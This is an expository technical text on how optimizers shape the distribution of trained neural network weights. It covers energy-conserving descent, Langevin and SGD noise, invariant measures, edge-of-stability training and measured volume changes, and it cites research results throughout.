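If the bowl had two hollows, even this distribution wouldn't predict which one a marble comes to rest in. A one-gram marble needs about 2 × 10¹⁶ times the typical thermal energy kT at room temperature to cross a ridge one centimetre high. In practice it will never cross by chance, so its position and velocity at release determine which hollow it ends in.

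On a computer, the loss is a number the hardware calculates, not the hardware's energy, so the canonical distribution doesn't favour low loss. If every pattern of stored bits corresponded to the same volume of physical states, the volume in the larger system would count each floating-point setting of the parameters equally, which is not uniform over parameter space either.

The larger system also doesn't mix the weights the way molecular motion mixes a gas, because engineers design memory so that heat rarely changes a stored bit. The probability of each trained network still depends on the probabilities of the initial weights, which come from the random number generator the programmer chose.

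## Energy-conserving optimizers

Without friction, training with momentum obeys Hamilton's equations, with the loss as potential energy. Liouville's theorem then applies, but the total energy never falls. A run that starts at rest in a bowl rolls through the minimum and climbs to its starting height on the other side. Fu and Wibisono (2025) note in *Hamiltonian Descent Algorithms for Optimization* that researchers have rarely used frictionless motion for optimization. Their method resets the velocity to zero from time to time, so the loss at each reset is no higher than at the one before. But each reset discards energy and collapses phase-space volume to zero.

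*Born-Infeld (BI) for AI* (De Luca and Silverstein, 2022) introduced *Energy Conserving Descent* (ECD), an optimizer that keeps total energy constant. Its Hamiltonian makes the weights move slowly where the loss is low. The motion preserves phase-space volume, so if it also mixes well, the microcanonical distribution predicts which weights training will produce.

### From an energy surface to a distribution over weights

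The microcanonical distribution is over both weights and momenta, but a programmer keeps only the weights. Integrating the joint distribution over all momenta gives the probability of any region of weights.

Take the ordinary Hamiltonian |p|²/2 + V(x), where V is the loss and x has d weights. At energy E, weights with loss V must have a momentum of length |p| = √(2(E − V)), in any direction. These momenta form a sphere in d dimensions, with an area proportional to |p|^(d−1). A thin shell of energies between E and E + δE has thickness δE/|p| in momentum space, because energy rises at rate |p| as the momentum lengthens. Multiplying area by thickness gives |p|^(d−2), so:

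density over weights ∝ (E − V)^(d/2 − 1)

With two weights the exponent is zero, so the density is uniform over all weights whose loss is below E. With ten weights the exponent is 4, so the density at zero loss is 16 times the density at a loss of E/2.

A higher density at the minimum doesn't make low loss likely, because little of the weight space is near it. In a quadratic bowl with d weights and a lowest loss of zero, the volume with loss below a level L is proportional to L^(d/2). This offsets the higher density, so the average loss is E/2 for any d. The probability that the loss is below E/10 is 0.1 with two weights and about 0.0009 with ten. Ordinary frictionless motion is therefore a poor optimizer even if it mixes perfectly.

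### A mass that grows as the loss falls

De Luca, Gatti and Silverstein (2023), in *Improving Energy Conserving Descent for Machine Learning*, use this Hamiltonian instead:

H = V|p|², with V = (F − F₀)^η

Here F is the loss, F₀ is the programmer's guess at its lowest possible value, and η is an exponent of at least 1. An ordinary particle has kinetic energy |p|²/2m, so this Hamiltonian describes a particle with no potential energy and a mass of 1/(2V), which increases as the loss falls.

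Conservation of energy requires |p| = √(E/V). By Hamilton's equations the velocity is 2Vp, so the speed is 2√(EV). At low loss the momentum is large but the speed is small.

The derivation then goes as before. The sphere of possible momenta has an area proportional to |p|^(d−1), and the shell's thickness is δE divided by the speed. Their product is proportional to V^(−d/2), which gives:

density over weights ∝ (F − F₀)^(−ηd/2)

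*Microcanonical Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (Robnik, De Luca et al., 2022) attributes such densities to the number of momenta available at each point and the time the particle spends there. Here, both effects raise the density where the loss is low. With ten weights, halving F − F₀ multiplies the density by 32 if η is 1 and by 1,024 if η is 2.

The 2022 algorithm uses a different Hamiltonian, √(V(V + |p|²)), which limits the speed to √V. For η = 1, it gives nearly the same density wherever V is far below E.

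A larger η concentrates results closer to the minimum. Suppose the loss is a round bowl and the guess F₀ is below the true minimum by an amount Δ. At the most probable distance from the minimum, the loss exceeds its lowest value by:

Δ(d − 1)/(1 + d(η − 1))

With a million weights, this excess is about a million times Δ when η = 1, about Δ when η = 2, and about Δ/10 when η = 11.

### How motion that preserves volume can lower the loss

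Liouville's theorem says that volume is preserved in the joint space of weights and momenta, so the weights can contract if the momenta expand. For one weight with V = x², the Hamiltonian is x²p², and the product xp stays constant. If xp is −1/2, Hamilton's equations reduce to x′ = −x and p′ = p. The weight then moves as it would under gradient flow on x²/2, while the momentum doubles each time the weight halves.

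In this example the guess F₀ is exactly right. According to *Classical and Quantum Speedups for Non-Convex Optimization via Energy Conserving Descent* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), if the guess is too high, the motion slows to a stop at weights whose loss equals the guess, short of the minimum, and if it is too low, the motion never stops.

If the guess for the minimum loss is exact, the energy surface has infinite volume near the minimum, because the momentum there has no upper limit. The density then can't be normalized to give probabilities. A guess that is too low avoids this, but if the whole surface has finite volume, Poincaré's recurrence theorem applies and almost every run keeps returning close to its starting weights. The loss is usually low only because low-loss states make up most of the surface's volume. The programmer must therefore choose when to stop, and that choice can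 affect the distribution of results. For instance, stopping as soon as the loss falls below a threshold favours minima that are easy to reach from the start.

Symmetries can also make the volume infinite. In the two-weight network with loss (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2, the density depends only on the product w₁w₂. For any fixed range of products, the corresponding area in weight space is spread log-uniformly over w₁, so the total area is infinite. The rescaling symmetry of ReLU neurons causes the same problem in larger networks. De Luca and colleagues allow for weight decay by adding to the loss a penalty proportional to the sum of squared weights. With this penalty, the volume is finite if η is above 1 and the guess is below the minimum.

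### Bounces and finite steps

Conserving energy doesn't ensure mixing. In a round bowl, for example, the motion also conserves angular momentum because of the bowl's symmetry. *Field-Level Inference with Microcanonical Langevin Monte Carlo* (2023) points out that any such symmetry confines the motion to part of the energy surface.

ECD therefore adds random *bounces*, which change the momentum's direction but not its length. A bounce leaves the energy unchanged because the Hamiltonian depends on the momentum only through its length. It also leaves the microcanonical distribution unchanged because that distribution is uniform over momentum directions.

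The 2022 algorithm picks a completely new direction after a set number of steps or when progress stalls. The 2023 version turns the momentum slightly at every step, by about ν√d radians, where the setting ν defaults to 10⁻⁵. For a network with ten million weights, this is about 0.03 radians per step, and the turns alone would take roughly 2,000 steps to remove most of the momentum's correlation with its original direction.

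Robnik and colleagues ran 500 simulations meant to sample a 50-dimensional normal distribution. After 10,000 steps, the typical error in the estimated variances was 70% without bounces and 2% with them.

Sun and colleagues prove that, for a single weight, a run without bounces never changes direction, so one that starts uphill climbs forever. They add random reversals and calculate how long a run takes to cross between wells. For a fixed error in the guess F₀, this time grows logarithmically with the barrier's height, whereas for stochastic gradient descent it grows exponentially. Their analysis covers one dimension and measures time in the continuous dynamics, not in computing steps.

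On a computer, the 2023 algorithm without its optional adjustments alternates two updates, with step size s:

p becomes p − sη∇F/(F − F₀)

x becomes x + 2sp/|p|²

Like the position update in the heavy-ball method, both preserve volume exactly for any step size. They conserve energy only approximately, and large steps can distort the distribution.

When training uses small random batches of data, the loss function changes from batch to batch, and the energy changes with it. Both versions rescale the momentum to restore the original energy. De Luca and Silverstein acknowledge that this rescaling changes the phase-space measure, but they expect the effect to be small.

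### Does the predicted distribution appear?

De Luca and Silverstein tested the prediction on a loss with two weights and two equally deep minima. One minimum has a curvature of about 0.86 in every direction and the other about 1.66. The volume near a minimum is inversely proportional to the square root of the product of its curvatures, so the flatter minimum should attract 1.93 times as many runs.

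The experiment used a thousand runs from the same point, each with a random bounce at the beginning. The observed ratio was within about 11% of the prediction. With this many runs, the ratio has a standard error of about 7%, so the gap is not strong evidence against the formula. An even split between the minima would have been much further off. Without bounces, the motion on this loss did not mix.

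This supports the formula for two weights, although it tests only the ratio between two minima, not the full density. De Luca and Silverstein also trained a network to solve an equation with two known solutions. With changing batches of data, 11 of 12 runs found one solution and one found the other, but there was no predicted ratio to compare this with.

On the Ackley function, a standard optimization test with many local minima, the 2022 algorithm got very close to the global minimum from 90 of 100 random starting points, with five runs allowed from each. Gradient descent with momentum came close from two. In image recognition, the 2022 algorithm's mean accuracy was 99.18% on MNIST and 92.43% on CIFAR-10, compared with 99.17% and 92.63% for SGD with momentum.

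De Luca and colleagues compared the 2023 version to Adam, AdamW (a variant of Adam that handles weight decay differently), and SGD with momentum. The table shows each optimizer's average score over two to ten runs, where higher is better.

| Task | ECD | SGD | Adam | AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images | 82.57 | 82.50 | 79.01 | 78.71 |
| Tiny ImageNet images | 66.44 | 64.83 | 61.67 | 59.84 |
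| ImageNet images, fine-tuning | 70.49 | 70.49 | 70.48 | 70.48 |
| Citation graph | 71.55 | 71.81 | 72.37 | 72.41 |
| Protein graph | 74.67 | 65.79 | 77.42 | 77.44 |
| Language tasks (GLUE), fine-tuning | 83.26 | 83.19 | 83.43 | 83.54 |

ECD had the best average over the six tasks, 74.83 compared with 74.06 for Adam, but it was clearly better than every other optimizer tested only on Tiny ImageNet.

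These scores don't test the predicted distribution. The closest check on a large network was an experiment that varied η on CIFAR-100. Raising η from 1 to 4 steadily lowered the training loss, as the formula suggests, but accuracy on new images improved only up to η = 2.5. The highest accuracy came from η = 1, after averaging the weights from late in training. Concentrating the distribution at low loss therefore didn't always produce the network that generalized best.

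In *Optimizers for Stabilizing Likelihood-free Inference*, De Luca, Nachman and colleagues (2025) apply ECD to particle physics, where random differences between trained networks can limit the precision of a measurement. They hoped that a concentrated distribution would make the results depend less on the initial weights. Their Hamiltonian keeps the speed constant, so the preference for low loss comes entirely from the number of available momenta. The density is the same as in the 2023 version.

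One task was to estimate how much more often each type of electron–positron collision occurs in real data than in a simulation. Over ten networks, the average error was 0.00148 with ECD, 0.00259 with tuned Adam and 0.00320 with Adam's default settings. The standard deviation between networks was about the same with ECD (0.00029) as with tuned Adam (0.00027). On a second task, with simulated proton collisions, ECD had a lower average error than Adam in all six set-ups, sometimes by very little.

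These runs probably did not last long enough to mix. The researchers switched the bounces off, and on the second task they stopped training when the error on held-out data stopped improving. They also chose η according to the number of training steps. A larger η shrinks the low-loss region where the distribution concentrates, which calls for smaller steps, so they estimated the largest η for which a fairly direct path could still reach that region in time. A run with time for only one such path may reach a low loss while still depending on where it started. The researchers say they cannot calculate the mixing time in advance for an arbitrary loss.

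### The Hamiltonian determines the distribution

Statisticians use similar dynamics to sample from a chosen distribution. The standard method, *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, simulates frictionless motion for a while, then draws a new random momentum, which changes the energy. Over many repetitions, the states follow the canonical distribution, and the statistician sets the potential energy so that the positions follow the chosen distribution.

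Robnik and colleagues achieve the same with a fixed energy. They choose a target distribution and find a Hamiltonian whose microcanonical distribution produces it, and they show that infinitely many Hamiltonians do so. With the ordinary kinetic energy |p|²/2, the method fails in two dimensions because the density is uniform for any potential energy.

This sampler is hard to apply to neural networks for the same reasons as ECD. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) starts several sampling runs from separately trained networks, so the runs can proceed in parallel and the results don't rely on a single run mixing across the whole energy surface. The first systematic study of the sampler with small random batches, *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, appeared only in 2026.

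The Liouville measure doesn't single out one distribution over weights, because a suitable Hamiltonian can produce almost any distribution. In the two-weight test, a designer could choose a Hamiltonian that makes the flatter minimum 1.93 times as probable as the other, equally probable, or a hundredth as probable, and the motion would preserve phase-space volume in each case. If the two minima computed different functions, this choice would also determine the probability of each function.

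Energy-conserving descent (ECD) uses the Hamiltonian H = V|p|², where p is the momentum. Applying this formula after a nonlinear change of coordinates generally gives a different Hamiltonian and a different distribution over the same networks, because changing coordinates preserves phase-space volume but can change the length |p|. For example, doubling the scale of a weight halves the matching momentum, so the volume stays the same but |p| changes.

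## Training with random noise

Gradient flow collapses every starting distribution onto critical points, and energy-conserving descent avoids this by preserving phase-space volume. Random noise can also prevent the collapse. The gradient of the loss concentrates the distribution of weights while the noise spreads it out, and the two effects can balance at a smooth distribution.

### Langevin dynamics and the Gibbs distribution

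The simplest model of noisy training is the *Langevin equation*, which physicists use for small particles in a fluid:

dx = −∇L(x) dt + √(2T) dW

The last term stands for random kicks. During a short time dt, each weight receives an independent, normally distributed kick with variance 2T dt, where T, called the temperature, sets the strength of the noise.

When the loss is kx²/2, gradient descent reduces the variance of x at a rate of 2k times the variance, and the noise adds 2T per unit of time. The two rates are equal when the variance is T/k. Any starting distribution with finite variance therefore approaches a normal distribution with variance T/k instead of a point mass.

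For a general loss, the probability density p follows the *Fokker–Planck equation*:

∂p/∂t = −∇·J, where J = −p∇L − T∇p

J is the probability current, the rate and direction in which probability flows at each point. Its first term moves probability toward lower loss, and its second moves it from regions of high density to regions of low density. The *Gibbs distribution*, the canonical distribution with the loss as the energy, has a density proportional to e^(−L/T). The gradient of this density is −p∇L/T, so −T∇p equals p∇L and the two terms of J cancel. The current is therefore zero everywhere, and the distribution doesn't change over time. *Lecture notes* (2026), a course text on the physics of neural networks, derives the same distribution by setting the current to zero.

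The Gibbs distribution exists only if e^(−L/T) has a finite integral over all the weights. As in energy-conserving descent, the integral is infinite for the two-weight network unless the programmer adds weight decay.

### A wide well and a narrow well

Suppose a loss with one weight has two equally deep wells, one with curvature 1 and the other with curvature 100. At low temperature T, the Gibbs density near a minimum with curvature k is a bell curve with a width proportional to √(T/k). The wide well therefore holds about ten times as much probability as the narrow one, or 91% of the total.

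With noise, a well's curvature affects its probability even if the basins don't change, unlike under gradient flow. A small difference in depth can offset this effect. The two wells would be equally probable if the floor of the wide well were 2.3T higher.

But noise takes a long time to produce this ratio. If the peak between the wells has a height of 1 and a curvature of −1, Hendrik Kramers's formula gives 2πe^(1/T)/√k as the average time a particle takes to escape over it from a well with curvature k. At T = 0.1, this is about 138,000 units of time for the wide well and 13,800 for the narrow one, while settling within the wide well takes about one unit.

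The table shows how slowly the probabilities change at this temperature if half of the runs start in each well.

| Time | Probability of the wide well |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 0.72 |
| 100,000 | 0.91 |

The *mixing time* is the time a distribution needs to come close to the invariant one. Halving the temperature to 0.05 multiplies the mixing time by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. In a run much shorter than the mixing time, each well keeps roughly the probability that its basin had under the initialization distribution.

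### Noise that varies with position

The Gibbs distribution weights ordinary volume by e^(−L/T). It uses ordinary volume because the noise is equally strong everywhere. Suppose instead that the strength of the noise is D(x), evaluated at the position before each kick:

dx = −L′(x) dt + √(2D(x)) dW

Setting the current to zero now gives a different density:

p(x) ∝ (1/D(x)) exp(−∫ L′(x)/D(x) dx)

*Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2023) uses this formula to derive several exact results about training.

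If the loss is flat and the weight stays within a bounded interval, the density is proportional to 1/D(x). If D is twice as large in the left half of the interval as in the right half, a long run spends a third of its time in the left half. Adding kicks of equal strength to log x instead of x gives the log-uniform distribution when the loss is flat. The noise therefore determines the measure of volume that the loss reweights.

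Suppose the loss in the example with two wells stays the same, but D is 0.1 on the wide well's side of the peak and 0.08 on the narrow well's side. The narrow well's probability rises from 9% to about 58%. If D is 0.05 on the narrow well's side, the narrow well is about 3,100 times as probable as the wide one. Weaker noise makes it harder to climb out of the narrow well, and this effect grows exponentially, whereas the wide well's advantage in width is only a factor of ten.

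### The noise in stochastic gradient descent

The noise in SGD comes from its random batches of examples. For small steps, researchers often approximate SGD by:

dx = −∇L(x) dt + √(ηC(x)/S) dW

Here η is the step size, S is the batch size, and C(x) is the covariance matrix of the gradients of individual examples. Doubling the step size or halving the batch size doubles the variance of the noise.

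Unlike Langevin noise, this noise depends on the weights and is much stronger in some directions than in others. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, measured C for small image networks and found that only 0.3% to 2% of its eigenvalues were distinguishable from zero. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), the noise may also include more very large kicks than a normal distribution would produce. A single large kick can carry a run over a barrier, so Kramers's formula may not apply.

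The noise can also vanish. If a network fits every training example perfectly, every example's gradient is zero, so every batch gives the same zero gradient.

For example, suppose a model has one weight w and outputs w for both of its training examples. Each step of SGD moves w a fraction a of the way towards the target of a randomly chosen example. If both targets are 1, w converges to 1 and the only invariant distribution is a point mass at 1.

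If the targets are 0.8 and 1.2, the noise never vanishes. With a = 1/2, each step maps the interval from 0.8 to 1.2 onto either its left half or its right half. Each map halves lengths, but the random choice of example makes up for this contraction because the two halves together cover the interval exactly. The uniform distribution is therefore invariant.

With a = 2/3, each step maps the interval onto its left third or its right third, so no step lands in the middle third. Repeating this leaves a gap in the middle of each remaining piece, and the invariant distribution lies on a Cantor set, which has zero length. Noise from a finite dataset therefore doesn't always produce a distribution with a density, even when the noise never vanishes.

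### Probability currents

A distribution is invariant if as much probability flows into each region as flows out. The Gibbs distribution meets a stricter condition called *detailed balance*, under which there is no net flow between any two neighbouring points. Without detailed balance, probability can circulate while the distribution stays the same.

Probability can circulate even when the loss is a bowl. Suppose the curvature is 1 along x and 4 along y, and the random kicks to the two weights have equal strength. If the kicks are independent, the weights follow the Gibbs distribution and are uncorrelated. If the kicks have a correlation of 0.5, the weights settle into a distribution with a correlation of 0.4, and probability circulates clockwise around the minimum about once every 9.6 units of time.

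The distribution is sometimes easy to calculate even when there is circulation. *The N-channel white-noise Schrödinger operator in all three Dyson classes* (2026) gives a condition on the drift under which one can write down the invariant density for constant noise, with or without currents. The density must still have a finite integral.

Chaudhari and Soatto applied these ideas to neural networks. They wrote SGD's invariant density as e^(−Φ/T) and showed that Φ equals the loss only if the noise has the same strength in all directions and at all weights. Otherwise the most probable weights need not be minima of the loss. Their derivation assumes that a unique invariant distribution exists and that the circulating part of the motion has zero divergence.

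They illustrated circulation with a two-well example in which strong rotation makes the weights circle a saddle. But the drift there is not the gradient of any loss, so the example doesn't show that SGD would behave this way. They also trained a small network for 100,000 passes through its data and found slow, partly periodic changes in the weights. This is weak evidence of closed loops, because even Langevin noise causes slow changes in directions where the loss has little curvature.

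A more direct test compares pairs of successive weight settings. Itin (2026), in *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning*, measures how much the curvature along a step changes from the step's start to its end. Swapping the two settings reverses the sign of this change, so its average would be zero under detailed balance. In image networks trained with momentum, the average differed from zero over the periods measured. This rules out detailed balance for the measured steps but doesn't identify the cause. Finite steps can break detailed balance even when the continuous motion they approximate satisfies it.

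### Exact and approximate long-run distributions

Ziyin and colleagues exactly solve a version of the two-weight network with output w₁w₂x, trained on many examples that it can't fit all at once. Gradient flow conserves h = w₁² − w₂². In the continuous approximation of SGD, each random kick points along (w₂, w₁), as the gradient does, so it doesn't change h to first order, but the second-order effect shrinks h exponentially. Langevin noise also kicks the weights along the hyperbola of constant w₁w₂, which makes h spread without limit.

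SGD's long-run distribution therefore lies on the lines where the two weights have equal absolute value. These lines have zero area, so the pair of weights has no probability density, although noise gives the product w₁w₂ one.

Too much noise destroys this density as well. Near zero, the noise is proportional to the weights, and it shrinks their typical size. If η/S exceeds the mean of xy divided by the variance of xy, where y is the target, both weights shrink to zero and the network learns nothing. For example, if x is standard normal and y equals x plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 10, the threshold is 1/102, or about 0.0098.

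Below the threshold, the invariant distribution is still not unique. Weights that start at exactly zero stay there, so the point mass at zero is invariant, as is any mixture of it and the spread-out distribution.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) studies a deeper linear network trained to imitate another network. In simulations, the strength of the main learned pattern converged to a single value when the targets had no random errors. For targets with random errors, an approximation that assumes detailed balance predicts a smooth distribution of strengths. The simulated distribution looked smooth at the times examined, but the researchers suspect that it would eventually narrow to a point.

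For more general losses, *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2024) proves that when steps are small, the probability near a connected set of critical points is roughly proportional to e^(−E/η) under any invariant distribution. The energy E depends on both the loss and the noise. If the noise is normal with the same variance σ² in all directions, E is 2L/σ², as in a Gibbs distribution with temperature ησ²/2. With other noise, the most probable set may not be the global minimum.

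The proof requires noise that never vanishes, so it doesn't cover networks that fit every example. It also gives probabilities only to leading exponential order, so when two wells have equal energies, the error can exceed the factor of ten that comes from their widths.

Azizian and colleagues avoid the continuous approximation because its small errors can add up before the distribution settles. As the steps shrink, the approximation becomes accurate over any fixed period, but the mixing time grows exponentially.

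In a later paper, *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (2025), they estimated how long SGD takes to reach the global minimum. The average time grows as e^(E/η), where E now depends on the barriers a run may have to cross. They tested this on a loss with three wells, starting 500 runs per step size in the middle well. Some runs went directly to the deepest well, but others first fell into the well on the opposite side. Escaping that well took so long that it dominated the average. The measured times grew with 1/η almost exactly as predicted.

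Nobody can measure the full distribution over the weights of a large network, but some of its properties are easier to estimate. In *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025), Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues trained image networks for 1.6 million steps at constant step sizes, keeping the total size of the weights fixed. They recorded the loss and used windows of 1,000 points along each run to estimate the entropy, which measures how spread out the distribution is. They defined the temperature as the change in loss per unit change in entropy.

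In a small network that couldn't fit every image, the temperature rose steadily with the step size. A larger network behaved similarly at moderate step sizes, but at small ones its loss and entropy kept falling and its temperature dropped towards zero. This is consistent with the noise vanishing as the network learns to fit every image. These results don't show that the weights follow a Gibbs distribution, because the researchers calculated the temperature from the same measurements and a window of one run can't cover regions the run hasn't reached yet.

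*Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2025) derives a Gibbs distribution for networks whose output depends only on the direction of the weight vector. The derivation assumes equal noise in every direction along the sphere of possible weight directions. Its prediction of how entropy changes with the step size and weight decay was accurate to about 3% in an image network. But Itin proves that the same relation follows from the network's symmetry alone, without a Gibbs distribution or detailed balance.

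### When the loss settles but the weights keep moving

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied larger networks in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*. They trained ResNet101, an image network, on photographs from ImageNet, and Transformer-XL, a language model, on text from Wikipedia. In both cases the loss levelled off late in training while the gradient over the whole dataset stayed well above zero, so the weights had not settled at a critical point.

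In tests of ResNet101 with several constant step sizes, smaller steps led to larger gradients. Longer training didn't help either. One run of 300 passes through the data made no clear progress after about 50. On CIFAR-10, a smaller set of images that a network can fit almost perfectly, the gradient did go to zero.

Zhang and colleagues explain the levelling off with an approximate invariant measure. They take all the weight settings a run has visited in n steps, give each the same probability, and ask how much one more step would change the average loss. For networks trained with weight decay from suitably bounded starting weights, they prove that, with high probability, this change shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. A similar theorem covers networks with batch normalization.

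The proof requires the loss to stay bounded. The changes in loss over a run add up to the difference between its final and initial values, so their average must approach zero as the run gets longer. Random batches add an error of order 1/√n. The theorem doesn't assume that the network fits its data, but for the same reason it implies little about any particular run. A loss that falls by 1 over a million steps changes by a millionth per step on average, even though training is still making progress. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the loss levels off at a low value.

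It also does not guarantee that the distribution of visited weights converges. Zhang and colleagues cite a counterexample by Jean-Christophe Yoccoz, in which a continuous map on a bounded space has time averages that never converge. They prove only that, for a map from a closed and bounded set to itself, the distributions converge to an invariant one along some sequence of increasing times. They leave open whether gradient descent can behave like Yoccoz's example, what one can say about the final weights rather than the average over a run, how the invariant measure depends on the network and the optimizer, and which dynamics approach it fastest.

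Runs that start from different weights could also approach different invariant measures. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) argues that a single invariant measure generally can't be expected to describe all runs, so their long-run averages may differ. The paper therefore studies the function the network computes, whose statistics might agree between runs even when those of the weights don't. Park and Yun (2025), in *Description of the Training Process of Neural Networks via Ergodic Theorem*, obtain averages that don't depend on the starting weights, but they assume noise with a density. A finite dataset has only finitely many possible batches, so the noise from choosing a batch has no density.

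Even a unique invariant measure would give the probabilities of trained networks only if training lasted long enough to approach it. Programmers usually lower the step size during training, which changes the invariant measure and makes crossings between wells exponentially rarer. Under Langevin-like noise, halving the step size or doubling the batch size squares the exponential factor in the crossing time. Once crossings are too rare to occur in the remaining steps, a run stays in its current well. That well can still depend on the initial weights and on how quickly the programmer lowered the step size.

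## Volume changes measured in trained networks

A finite step of gradient descent with step size η has the Jacobian I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian at the current weights. If the curvatures there are λ₁, …, λ_d, the determinant is:

det = (1 − ηλ₁)(1 − ηλ₂) ⋯ (1 − ηλ_d)

For very small steps, this is close to 1 − η(λ₁ + … + λ_d), which matches the divergence of gradient flow. The table shows how larger steps change a short length in a direction with curvature λ.

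| ηλ | Length after one step, relative to before |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5, with the direction reversed |
| 2 | 1, with the direction reversed |
| 2.5 | 1.5, with the direction reversed |

A direction expands if its curvature is negative or above 2/η. It contracts most when its curvature is 1/η.

Maclaurin and colleagues needed this determinant to estimate volume loss in digit-recognition networks with up to 2 million weights. Computing it exactly would take too long, so they replaced the log of each factor with −ηλ − (ηλ)². They could then estimate the sum of these terms by multiplying a random vector by the Hessian twice. They write that SGD "usually decreases entropy", meaning that it usually concentrates the distribution of weights.

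The amount of contraction was a poor predictor of a network's quality. A score that penalized lost volume was highest for a network with 30 hidden neurons, but networks with 300 did best on new images. Maclaurin and colleagues suspect that the score penalized contraction in weights that mattered early in training but not at the end.

### Steps that fold the weight space

Gradient flow never brings two different starting points together in finite time. Gradient descent doesn't either, if every curvature is below some bound K in absolute value and the step size η is below 1/K. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016) gives a short proof. If one step took two settings of the weights to the same place, the distance between them would equal η times the size of the difference between their gradients. That size is at most K times the distance, and ηK is below 1, so the distance must be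 zero.

Larger steps can fold the space. On the two-well loss (x² − 1)²/4 with a step size of 2, each step replaces x with 3x − 2x³. The points −1.22, 0 and 1.22 all land on 0, and every other point between −√2 and √2 also has three points that land on it. This is because each step triples θ when x is written as √2 sin θ. Small differences between runs therefore triple at each step on average, and almost no run settles in either well.

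This step preserves the density 1/(π√(2 − x²)), a stretched version of the logistic map's U-shaped distribution. Gradient flow cannot preserve such a distribution on this loss because it always lowers the loss, whereas steps this large do not always lower it.

Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, show how this behaviour develops on the two-well loss. With small steps, runs converge to a well. As the step size grows, they alternate between two values, then four, and so on until the motion becomes chaotic.

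A gradient descent step can also map a region of positive volume to zero volume. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks*, give the example of a loss that equals x² whenever |x| is above 2. With a step size of 1/2, every point in that range lands on 0. They prove that for neural networks, a step of gradient descent or SGD can do this only at a set of step sizes with total length zero. At any other step size, a starting distribution with a density still has one after any finite number of steps. The proof covers ReLU units, convolutional layers and the attention layers of transformers.

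In the two-weight network, runs with step size η can't settle at solutions with a curvature above 2/η. The flattest solutions have a curvature of 2, so none is stable once η exceeds 1. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates* (2024) proves that for linear networks with too large a step size, the starting points that converge to any critical point have zero total volume.

*Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (Liang and Montúfar, 2025) gives the largest step size at which gradient descent converges for almost every starting point of the two-weight network. This limit is about 0.83 near (2, 0), for example. Just below the limit, the end point is very hard to predict, because any small region that straddles the boundary between convergence and divergence contains starting points that lead to solutions with curvatures across the whole range from 2 to 2/η.

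With weight decay, the boundary becomes a fractal, with detail at every scale. Liang and Montúfar attribute both effects to folding, because each step covers part of the weight space three times. They found similar behaviour when they trained a three-layer ReLU network on two classes of CIFAR-10 images. At moderate step sizes, the largest curvature at the end of training was close to 2/η. At larger step sizes, it varied over almost the whole range below 2/η, and small changes in the step size changed it.

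### Training at the edge of stability

In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that the largest curvature often rises during training until it reaches about 2/η and then hovers there, a regime called the *edge of stability*. In a bowl with curvature above 2/η, the weights would swing ever more widely, but in real networks the loss goes up and down from step to step and still falls over longer periods.

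At the edge of stability, the sharpest direction contributes almost nothing to the change in volume, because ηλ is close to 2 and |1 − 2| = 1. For such a direction, the approximation that Maclaurin and colleagues used gives a log volume change of −6 instead of 0, a false contraction by a factor of about 400. They assumed step sizes small enough to keep ηλ below 1, which doesn't hold at the edge, so their method would exaggerate the contraction there.

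Momentum and random batches change the limit. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) finds that with small batches, a measure of the curvature of the loss on individual batches levels off at 2(1 − β)/η, where β is the momentum coefficient. With large batches, it levels off closer to the limit for training on the whole dataset, which is 2(1 + β)/η for the heavy-ball method. If β is 0.9, these two values are 0.2/η and 3.8/η.

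In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models with 43 million to 787 million weights train near the edge of stability. At each of over 3,000 saved checkpoints from more than 100 training runs, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation, added a term to cancel any negative curvature, and simulated training with a range of step sizes. At many checkpoints, the simulated weights diverged at step sizes slightly above the one in use, so training was near the edge. Training was not near the edge when the batches were small or the step size had fallen far enough.

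The study also found negative curvature throughout training, so ordinary training steps expand some directions even in models of this size. After the early phase, the negative curvature was at most a tenth as strong as the largest positive curvature. The study measured only the most extreme curvatures, so it doesn't show whether total volume grows or shrinks.

### The Jacobian of a whole training run

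In December 2024, Belrose and Scherlis published a direct measurement of the volume change in a small network. They differentiated through an entire training run to get the Jacobian of the final weights with respect to the initial ones. Training turns a tiny ball of starting points into an ellipsoid. The *singular values* of the Jacobian are the lengths of the ellipsoid's axes relative to the ball's diameter, so their product is the factor by which training multiplies the ball's volume.

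The network had one hidden layer of 64 neurons and 4,810 weights in total. It learned to recognize small images of digits in 25 passes through the data, by which time its training loss was close to zero. The singular values fell into three groups:

- About 3,000 were extremely close to one. The directions before and after training were also nearly identical, so training carried small differences along them through almost unchanged.
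- About 500 were above one, some by orders of magnitude. Training amplified differences in these directions, which it can do only because the loss is not convex, as long as the step size is stable.
- About 750 were below one, so training partly cancelled differences in these directions.

The groups have no sharp boundaries. Elsewhere in the paper, Belrose and Scherlis count about 750 expanding directions and about 1,000 contracting ones.

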